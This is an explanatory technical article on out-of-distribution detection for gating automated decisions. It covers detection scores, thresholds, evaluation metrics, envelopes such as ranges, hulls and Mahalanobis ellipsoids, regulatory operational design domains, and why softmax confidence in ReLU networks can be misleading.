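# Out-of-distribution detection as a gate on automated decisions

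## How a detector decides which inputs a model may act on

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data used to train and test a model. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017, though statisticians had been looking for unusual data points for decades. The task exists because the developers of most models make a closed-world assumption, which is that every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data, and the models have no output for inputs that don't.

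A classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia" returns one of those two labels for any image. If a filing mistake sends it an X-ray of a knee, it will still return one of them, and the label will be meaningless. This example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson et al., 2024), which also cites a study that found frequent labelling errors in CT exams, so wrong images do reach such systems. Such a label can still come with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier, which may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs.

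A gate is a check that allows or blocks an automated decision depending on the input. An input is in-distribution, or valid, if it comes from the same distribution as the data developers used to validate the system, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

### The four parts of a gate

A gate works through four parts in a fixed order.

1. An input arrives. The gate may read the raw image, or the numbers that the classifier computes from the image on its way to a label.
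2. A scoring function turns the input into a single number, the score, which is high when the input looks foreign. Detection methods differ mainly in this step.
3. The gate compares the score with a threshold, a value that someone fixed beforehand.
4. An action follows. Below the threshold the input passes and the automated decision goes ahead. At or above it the gate flags the input and the system withholds the decision, usually passing the case to a person or a fallback system.

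Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering some 40 detection methods, write the second and third steps as a formula:

G(x) = 1 (flag) if S(x) ≥ λ, and G(x) = 0 (pass) if S(x) < λ,

where x is the input, S the scoring function and λ the threshold. If λ is 0.65, a chest film that scores 0.20 passes and a knee that scores 0.90 does not. Some papers turn the score round, so that high means familiar. This changes nothing except the direction of the inequality, but it is easy to trip over when comparing two of them.

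The detector can be built into the model or run separately. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that a built-in detector takes less computation, since there is only one algorithm to run, but that its performance depends closely on the model it is supposed to check. A separate detector provides a more independent check but requires a second algorithm.

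### False alarms and misses

A gate can go wrong in two ways.

| | Gate passes the input | Gate flags the input |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | correct | false alarm |
| OOD input | miss | correct |

A false alarm on a chest film costs a radiologist some time. A miss puts a meaningless label into a patient's record.

Papers name these errors inconsistently. In statistics, a false positive is a false alarm, which here means a valid input that the detector flags. Much of the machine-learning literature treats valid inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that passes. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced an early detector called ODIN, uses the second convention. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) and OpenOOD v1.5 use the first. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and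 Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found papers that report different quantities under the same abbreviation, and some that never state which class is positive. "False alarm" and "miss" are safer terms because their meaning doesn't depend on which class is positive.

### Kinds of shift

Labelled data have a distribution over inputs x and labels y together, and that distribution can move in more than one way.

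In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the known labels still apply. Formally, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. For the chest classifier, a new scanner with sharper contrast would cause a covariate shift, because it would change how the films look but not which ones show pneumonia.

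In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class outside the model's list, as the knee does. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent and uses a bicycle as its example of an unknown category. An input can therefore show both shifts at once, such as an image of a bicycle at night given to a model trained on daytime images of cars.

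Whether a covariate shift should stop a model from acting on an input depends on the task, and researchers disagree about the default. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a survey of detectors for networks of linked items such as payments or atoms, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a graph of a known class from a new domain. It is valid if the detector is meant to find new classes, and OOD if it is meant to find new sources. Yang and colleagues report that most work targets semantic shift alone, since developers usually want a model to handle changes of style. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where an operator may want predictions only on images that match the training distribution exactly.

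Even with the target settled, the boundary can be hard to place. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, 2022) took a network that was 93.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These figures don't establish at which step the images became out-of-distribution, so someone has to choose, and a detector's measured miss rate is meaningful only relative to that choice.

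Inputs with a semantic shift also differ in how closely they resemble valid ones. Those that resemble them closely are called near-OOD, and the rest far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022) classes a data set as near-OOD if it has only a semantic shift, and as far-OOD if it also has an obvious change of style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the later version of the benchmark uses photographs of other objects as near-OOD inputs, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD inputs. For the chest classifier, an abdominal X-ray would be near-OOD and a holiday photograph far-OOD.

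### Outliers, errors and drift

Three other tasks use much of the same machinery, and people often confuse them with OOD detection.

Outlier detection searches a given collection for points that differ markedly from the rest. Yang and colleagues note that all the observations are available from the start, with no split between training data and later inputs. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of a collection where cats are the norm. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier, while a dog comes from another distribution altogether. Similarly, in a hospital, a chest film of a patient whose heart lies on the right side is an outlier. But if the validation data included such patients at their natural frequency, the film is also a valid input, and flagging it is a false alarm. Conversely, if forty films in a batch of a hundred show knees, none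 of the knee films is an outlier, but all of them are OOD. According to the review, the detection methods are essentially the same under either name, so a score based on rarity will tend to flag the unusual heart along with the knee.

Predicting the model's own errors, often called failure prediction, is a separate task because those errors don't always fall on OOD inputs. When the model labels an ordinary chest film with a faint pneumonia "normal", the input is valid but the prediction is wrong. When it correctly labels a film from the new scanner, the film is still OOD if the operator has chosen to count covariate shift. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a detector of new classes should pass all covariate-shifted images, while a failure detector should pass only those that the model classifies correctly.

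Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every OOD input and no valid one, and counted how many of the model's errors it caught. In 18 tests with new classes, the median share caught was below 93%. The detector did worse with covariate shifts and with adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool the model). The 93% figure probably overstates how well the detector would do in practice, because it depends on how many OOD inputs the test contains, and test sets contain many. If 20 of 1,000 inputs come from unknown classes and the model errs on 5% of the valid ones, it makes 49 errors on valid inputs and 20 on OOD inputs. The perfect detector catches the 20 but misses the 49, which are about 71% of all the errors.

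The choice of target can change which detector looks better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared a simple detector, which uses the classifier's highest class probability, with another called GradNorm. On one standard measure, the simple detector was 27.54% worse when every validation image counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified images did. Similarly, *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did poorly at predicting failures.

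In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each input two separate scores, one for whether it is in-distribution and one for whether the predicted label is trustworthy. The system acts only if the input meets the threshold for both. In their experiments, this produced more reliable classifiers than a single score, although the added OOD score helped mainly with far-OOD inputs and very little with near-OOD ones.

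Drift detection looks for changes in a stream of inputs over time. One knee X-ray among a year of chest films is an OOD input, but it doesn't mean the stream has drifted. Zamzmi and colleagues separate the task of flagging a single foreign image from that of detecting a rise in the daily share of foreign images, from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. A stream can also drift without containing any input that a gate should stop. If an influenza season triples the share of pneumonia films, the mix changes but each film is still of a familiar kind. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of OOD excludes this case because it requires the new distribution to lie almost wholly where the reference distribution has practically no probability. A gate that examines one film at a time would correctly pass them all without detecting the change in the stream.

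### AUROC and FPR@95

Two numbers dominate published results. Ten invented scores are enough to show how both work.

| Input type | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of valid inputs flagged as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more foreign than a random valid one, with a tie counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Here, pairing each of the five OOD inputs with each of the five valid inputs gives 25 comparisons. The OOD input at 0.25 scores above two valid inputs, the one at 0.50 scores above four, and the other three score above all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 21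 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

No threshold entered the calculation, and the result recommends none. The same ten scores allow very different gates:

| Threshold | False alarms (of 5 valid) | Misses (of 5 OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

All three have an AUROC of 0.84. Dividing every score by ten would not change the ranking or the AUROC, but a gate still set at 0.45 would then pass every input, including the knees.

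FPR@95 does fix a threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of valid inputs, so it is a miss rate, even though FPR stands for "false positive rate". With only five valid inputs, the threshold has to pass all of them, so it sits just above 0.60. Two of the five OOD inputs, at 0.25 and 0.50, also pass, so FPR@95 is 40%. Under the reversed convention, FPR@95 is the share of valid inputs flagged when the gate catches 95% of OOD inputs. With only five OOD inputs, the gate has to catch all of them, which requires a threshold of 0.25 or lower. At 0.25 it also flags three of the five valid inputs, so the same detector and data give an FPR@95 of 60%.

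Both measures also depend on which OOD inputs the testers picked. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with one threshold that gave 5% false alarms. It missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (assorted objects), 11.4% from LSUN (scenes) and 50.9% from SVHN (house numbers). The AUROC on the house numbers was still fairly high, at 0.899, although ODIN missed half of them at that threshold. A second detector, SNGP, missed only about 5% of the house numbers but 14.1% of Tiny ImageNet at the same false-alarm rate, so a set that is hard for one detector may be easy for another.

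Detection performance also differs between the near and far groups. For the detector that uses the highest class probability, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.760 on near OOD and 0.852 on far OOD with ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Some of that gap arises because they sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how hard detectors had found them. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, the detector scored higher on near OOD (0.803) than on far OOD (0.778).

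## Drawing the envelope of validated inputs

An envelope is the region of inputs where someone has tested a system and accepted its performance. The gate passes inputs inside it and flags those outside. To draw an envelope, a designer needs a list of measured variables and usually a reference set, the data that define what counts as normal. The designer doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the method also works for a model bought from someone else.

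### Ranges and convex hulls

The simplest envelope gives each variable a permitted range. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses such an envelope for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close.

| Variable | Permitted values |
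|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s |
| Previous advisory | one from a fixed list |

A list of limits for each variable marks out a rectangle when there are two variables and a box when there are more. Anyone can read the list, and the gate can report which variable is outside its limits.

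A box permits every combination of permitted values, though, including some that nobody has reason to test. Suppose the intruder is 1,400 ft above and closest approach is 5 seconds away. Even if each aircraft moved towards the other's altitude at the full 3,200 ft/min, the gap would shrink by only 533 ft, so they can't collide. With 20 seconds left, it could shrink by 2,133 ft, so the same altitude difference is dangerous. Stefani and colleagues use physical relations like this to decide which combinations need testing, cutting the number by roughly 60%.

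The convex hull follows the data more closely. It is the smallest region that contains every reference point and also every straight line between two points of the region. With two variables it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Formally, an input x is in the hull of the reference points x₁, …, xₙ if

x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where no weight w is negative and the weights add up to 1.

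If two variables rise and fall together, their hull is a narrow strip that leaves out the empty corners a box would include.

### The ellipsoid

An ellipsoid needs only the averages of the variables and a description of how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936:

D² = (x−μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x−μ)

x is the column of the input's values, and μ is the column of their means in the reference set. S is the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each variable on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. S⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column into a row so that the product is a single number. With one variable, D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, D² is still a squared distance from the mean, measured relative to the spread of the data in the direction from the mean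 to the input. Points with equal D² form an ellipse (an ellipsoid in three or more dimensions), and the designer picks one as the edge of the envelope.

Take two standardised variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9. They might be people's height and arm span. Then S has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and the formula works out as

D² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

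The point (2, −2) would represent a tall person with very short arms. Its D² is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. A normal distribution has 99.73% of its values within three standard deviations of the mean, and the ellipse that contains the same share of values for two normal variables has D² = 11.8 at its boundary.

| Point | Each value within ±3? | D² | Ellipse with limit 11.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | yes | 4.2 | pass |
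| (2, −2) | yes | 80 | flag |
| (3.2, 3.2) | no | 10.8 | pass |

The score is 80 because the data vary little along the diagonal from tall with short arms to short with long arms. The variance in that direction is only 0.1, so the standard deviation is 0.316. The point (2, −2) lies 2.83 from the centre, which is 8.9 standard deviations. The third row shows the opposite disagreement, where someone very tall with equally long arms falls outside both ranges but fits the pattern.

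The limit of 11.8 assumes normal data and exact values of μ and S. If the designer estimates both from 50 reference points, the limit must rise to about 14.0 to keep the same false-alarm rate. Data that form separate clusters cause a worse problem. Suppose half the films in a reference set show newborns about 50 cm long and the other half show adults about 170 cm tall. A child of 110 cm is at the mean and gets a D² of 0, the lowest possible score, even though the testing included no children. The range and hull checks also accept the child. Stefani and colleagues list this insensitivity to gaps as a known drawback of the hull.

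### The applicability domain of toxicity models

Chemists have used envelopes for decades to decide when to trust a (quantitative) structure-activity relationship model, or QSAR, which predicts a property such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. In November 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five pieces of information that should accompany a QSAR when a regulator considers it (OECD, 2004). The third is "a defined domain of applicability". According to an accompanying note, these models are simplifications, so they predict reliably only for certain types of structure, physicochemical properties and mechanisms of action. The note recommends further work on how to draw the domain but doesn't prescribe a method. The requirement is still on the OECD's (2023) model checklist for assessors.

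The developer usually draws the domain from the training compounds, since, as Todeschini, Consonni and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, put it, reliable predictions are generally limited to structurally similar chemicals. One widely used method is the leverage rule, which comes from linear regression. There, the leverage of a data point measures how strongly its own measured value pulls the fitted line towards it. For a chemical with descriptors x (numbers such as molecular weight, with a 1 in front for the constant term),

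h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where X holds one such row for each of the n training compounds. The leverages of the training compounds add up to p, the number of fitted coefficients, so their average is p/n. The rule flags any chemical whose leverage exceeds three times that average, 3p/n.

This limit also defines an ellipsoid, because h = 1/n + D²/(n−1). With 100 training compounds and two descriptors, p is 3 and the limit is 0.09, or a D² of 7.9. If the descriptors follow a normal distribution, about 2% of valid chemicals exceed it, compared with 0.27% for the D² limit of 11.8. The factor of three is a convention, and the false-alarm rate it produces changes with the number of descriptors.

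### The operational design domain of vehicles and aircraft

Makers of automated vehicles call their envelope the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. The 2018 edition, as reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), defines an ODD as the operating conditions a driving automation system is designed for, including limits on weather, place, time of day and type of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives as examples a feature for slow traffic on controlled-access freeways in fair weather with good lane markings, and a vehicle that drives only in a fixed area, in daylight and at up to 25 mph.

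ISO 34503 specifies how to organise and write down such conditions. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, the standard applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, because a level 5 vehicle can operate everywhere. A gate can check a limit of 25 mph directly, but to check "fair weather" it needs a definition in measurable terms, such as millimetres of rain per hour, and a sensor to take the measurements.

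The manufacturer sets the limits and has to defend them. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers have to supply evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Guidance from the University of York calls for evidence that the vehicle drives safely inside its operational design domain, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer can't show sufficient safety within the chosen conditions, the guidance suggests restricting them further.

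Drafters of the UN guidance have also encountered the problem of combined conditions. A vehicle might be safe at 60 mph on a dry road but only at 40 mph in rain, so separate ranges for speed and rain would wrongly permit 60 mph in rain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal to state explicitly that dependencies exist between the values of the conditions as well as between the conditions themselves.

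In European aviation, the company that applies for approval sets the limits. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued guidance in 2024 that distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning component. The component's ODD can include variables that matter only to the model, such as a camera's contrast or the blur from vibration. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's where the model performs too poorly, and occasionally wider if that improves the model. Experts in the system and in the model's development then review the ranges and their dependencies. The applicant must also write a requirement for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

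How to do all this in practice is less settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a table format for the definitions because, according to its abstract, developers have had no further guidance on them. EASA has since put forward formal specifications on AI trustworthiness for comment.

For evidence, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small cells and counting the data points in each. Stefani and colleagues apply a stricter criterion, requiring at least one executed scenario in every relevant cell. Before any reduction, 100 bins for altitude, 60 for time and 32 for each vertical rate make 6.1 million cells, more than three times the 1.97 million recorded states the team had. They acknowledge that a filled cell shows that someone ran the system there, but not that the system behaved correctly.

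Stefani and colleagues remove a combination of inputs only if it is provably impossible or harmless. They would make an exception for an improbable combination only with the certification authority's consent. An ellipsoid, by contrast, excludes combinations because they were rare in the reference data. Excluding rare combinations would be a poor choice for a collision-avoidance system, because the near-collisions it exists to handle are rare.

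### Outliers in the reference set

A single bad point can make a range or a hull too large. If a reference set of chest films includes a knee X-ray by mistake, and the designer uses the smallest and largest values as limits, the ranges stretch to include the knee. The hull also extends to the knee and covers everything between it and the chest films.

With an ellipsoid, outliers inflate S and thereby lower their own scores, an effect that statisticians call masking. Suppose that, in the height and arm-span example, a data-entry error puts copies of (2, −2) into a reference set of 100 people. If ε is the share of copies, the score of that point becomes approximately

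D² = 8(1−ε) / (0.1 + 8ε).

| Copies among 100 points | D² of (2, −2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 8 |

A cleaning step that removes points with D² above 11.8 would catch one copy or five, but not ten. Small reference sets have the same problem even without copies, because no point in a set of n can have a D² above (n−1)²/n. For 13 points this maximum is 11.1, so a limit of 11.8 can't flag any of them, however extreme.

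The standard remedy is to compute μ and S from a core of the data. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset, often about half the points, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the subset with the most compact ellipsoid. Ten copies in a hundred then have little influence, but the method fails if most of the points are bad.

EASA mentions keeping outliers, capping their values or sometimes removing them, depending on the effect on data quality. Removing a genuine outlier is risky. For example, if the designer deletes patients with right-sided hearts from the data, the gate will probably flag the next such patient.

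### Variables missing from the list

A gate can detect differences only in the variables it measures. Two inputs with the same recorded values get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that calculates temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. If the permitted range runs from 0 to 100, a reading of 20 passes, and the system treats a mild day as a freezing one, since 20 °F is about −7 °C. The check misses the error because the list has no entry for the unit. Similarly, a chemical with an unremarkable weight and solubility may cause harm through a mechanism that none of the training compounds share. In VerticalCAS, an intruder aircraft that is about to level off can have the same five values as one that will keep climbing.

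The designer can add variables, but only those that someone thinks of. Each one makes testing harder, because a variable with ten bins multiplies the number of cells by ten.

A model may have gaps even inside a well-chosen envelope. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to a car's ODD but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. An envelope defined by weather, speed and road type would not exclude that sign, and testing would reveal the gap only if the test set included enough examples of the sign.

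### Inputs outside the envelope that the model handles well

An input outside the envelope is untested, but the model may still get it right. In Guérin and colleagues' experiment with brightened photographs, the classifier was still 80.4% accurate after the first increase in brightness. A brightness limit that excluded those images would have withheld about four correct labels for every wrong one. That limit would be too strict for sorting holiday pictures, but it might suit reading X-rays, where a radiologist can take over.

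Developers can reduce this drawback by testing the model just outside the limit and widening the envelope if the model still performs well. EASA's guidance describes defining an ODD as an iterative process and suggests that developers could stop once the model meets its performance requirements. If they widened the limits without such tests, the envelope would include inputs on which the model had not been validated.

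### Why the convex hull fails for images and text

The examples so far have had between one and five variables. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072, because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has three colour values. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the reference data, even when it comes from the same distribution.

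A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every reference point in at least one direction. Checking each variable's range tests only the directions of the variables, whereas the hull covers every direction, and each added dimension creates more of them.

If d independent variables each have a standard normal distribution, a typical new point lies about √d from the centre. In the direction of that point, the reference points have a standard deviation of 1, and the most extreme of N points lies at roughly √(2 ln N). With 100 variables, the new point is at 10 and the most extreme of a million reference points is at about 5, so the new point falls outside their convex hull. It would take more than 10²¹ reference points for one to lie as far out as 10 in that direction. The number required grows exponentially with d, and Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem with the same implication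 for points spread evenly through a ball.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains the effect by noting that in high dimensions, most of a shape's volume is near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius, where a new point can easily fall outside the hull of the others.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. In one experiment they used ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to compute 512 numbers, called features, from each image. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

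| Data set | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The test images came from the same data sets as the training images, so a gate should treat all of them as valid. A gate that used the ImageNet hull with 30 features would raise a false alarm on 99% of them, even with a million training images as its reference set.

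Real images may vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels implies, but that alone does not prevent the required number of reference points from growing exponentially. Balestriero and colleagues found exponential growth even for artificial data on a bent line, where one number fixes the position of each point. The requirement depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a line with enough bends needs many dimensions to contain it.

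Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the data's curved structure should be flattened before checking whether test points fall inside the training hull. The paper used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The autoencoder compressed the 128 features in the last hidden layer of small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and needed only about four to eight numbers to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. Most test images fell inside the training hull in that compressed space.

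The two results are compatible, since they measure hulls in different spaces, but the second isn't enough to make the hull a good gate. Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment used ordinary test images, so it doesn't measure how many foreign images would also land inside the hull. Compression may put them there by discarding what sets them apart. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. All eight lost the information about which points lay outside.

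Both papers also conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor guide to accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues point out that successful models routinely handle inputs outside it, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that an input's closeness to the training points tracked accuracy better.

The simpler envelopes don't work well on raw pixels either. In a large and varied reference set, nearly every pixel will be almost black in some images and almost white in others, so ranges would pass practically any image, including the knee. An ellipsoid for 3,072 variables needs a covariance matrix with 4.7 million distinct entries, and the matrix has no inverse unless the reference set contains more than 3,072 images. The matrix would have over 11 billion distinct entries for an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values by Balestriero and colleagues' count.

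For text, the designer first has to turn words into numbers. Suppose each variable counts one word from a dictionary. If a word never appears in the reference set, its count there is always zero, so any letter that contains it falls outside both the ranges and the hull. An ordinary letter with one unusual word would therefore cause a false alarm.

Envelopes for images and text work better when drawn around a few measured properties, such as exposure, scanner model and patient age for a film, or language and length for a document. These envelopes can flag an overexposed film or a letter in the wrong language, but they would pass an X-ray of the wrong body part, such as a knee, if it had normal exposure and came from the usual scanner. To catch that X-ray, the gate needs information about the image's content, which can come from the classifier's confidence or from Mahalanobis distances computed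 on its internal features.

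## Using the model's confidence as the test

Before a classifier picks a label, it computes a number for every possible label, and those numbers show how clear the choice was. A gate can use them as its score without a list of measured variables or further training. The simplest such score is also the earliest, and according to *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between detectors, it is still the most cited.

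### Logits, softmax and four scores

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability and becomes the label. Suppose the chest classifier has three classes (normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis) and gives a film the logits 2, 5 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so pneumonia gets a probability of 148.4/158.5, or 93.6%.

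Four common scores come from these numbers.

- The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the probabilities, often just called the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline for later methods to beat.
- The maximum logit is the largest logit, before softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that it outperformed earlier detectors on large sets of images with hundreds of classes.
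- Entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K). It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all classes have equal shares.
- Energy is −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). It comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*.

The table gives all four for the film, and then again after adding the same constant, −7, to every logit.

| Score | Foreign inputs should score | Logits 2, 5, 1 | Logits −5, −2, −6 |
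|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | low | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Maximum logit | low | 5 | −2 |
| Entropy | high | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Energy | high | −5.07 | 1.93 |

Adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by the same factor, which cancels. MSP and entropy therefore depend only on the differences between logits, while the maximum logit and energy also depend on their overall level. A hospital that buys a model which returns only probabilities can compute MSP and entropy, but not the maximum logit or energy.

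The right-hand column might belong to the knee X-ray. The X-ray looks little like any of the three classes, but it resembles pneumonia slightly more than the other two, and softmax turns that into 93.6%. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, attributes such inflated confidence to the competition that softmax creates between classes. It also tests a model that decides separately whether the input belongs to each class. This model converts each logit z to a probability using 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so a logit of 5 becomes 99.3% and a logit of −2 becomes 11.9%.

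Liu and colleagues compared a valid image with a photograph of a house number and found nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. However, the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training doesn't directly fix the level of the logits. Each model therefore has to be tested to see whether that level helps distinguish out-of-distribution inputs.

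### The two premises

The argument for a gate of this kind has two premises:

1. On a foreign input, the model is uncertain which label to choose.
2. On a valid input, it is not.

If both premises held without exception, some threshold would separate the two groups perfectly. A gate can be useful without perfect separation, but any exception to the first premise may cause a miss, and any exception to the second may cause a false alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that softmax probability is misleading when viewed in isolation, because it can be high even for wrong answers and foreign inputs. They claimed only that it tends to be higher for valid inputs that the model gets right.

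There is good evidence for that tendency. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that OOD inputs often produce flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. The strength of the tendency varies a great deal across the experiments in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). The table gives their results for MSP, where a high FPR@95 means that it missed many OOD inputs.

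| Classifier trained on | Test images | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | valid | 0.991 | – | – |
| | grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.492 | 0.996 | 0.3% |
| | handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST) | 0.821 | 0.883 | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | valid | 0.949 | – | – |
| | other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.856 | 71.5% |
| | house numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% |
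| | random noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 81.8% |

The digit classifier rejects photographs almost perfectly. But the CIFAR-10 classifier is more confident about random noise than about photographs of unfamiliar objects, so its confidence does not fall steadily as inputs become less like its training data.

### Why a ReLU network can grow confident far from its data

Hein and colleagues also proved that for a very common type of network, built from linear steps and rectified linear units (ReLUs), confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

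The theorem takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. The proof goes as follows.

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions.
2. As α grows, the input αx moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
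3. Inside that last region, the logit of class k is bₖα + aₖ, a straight line with slope bₖ.
4. The class with the steepest slope overtakes the others, and its lead over each of them then grows without limit.
5. If its leads over the other classes are d₁, d₂, and so on, its softmax probability is 1/(1 + exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + …), which tends to 1.

If two classes have logits of 0.3α and 0.1α, the first leads by 0.2α. The model's confidence in that class rises from 55% at α = 1 to 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50, although the input has only become more extreme.

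The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition, and it leaves ties only in exceptional directions. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, doesn't help because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit. Entropy also fails, because it goes to zero as one probability goes to 1. By both the maximum logit and energy scores, the input looks more and more familiar if the largest slope among the logits is positive, and more and more unfamiliar if it is negative.

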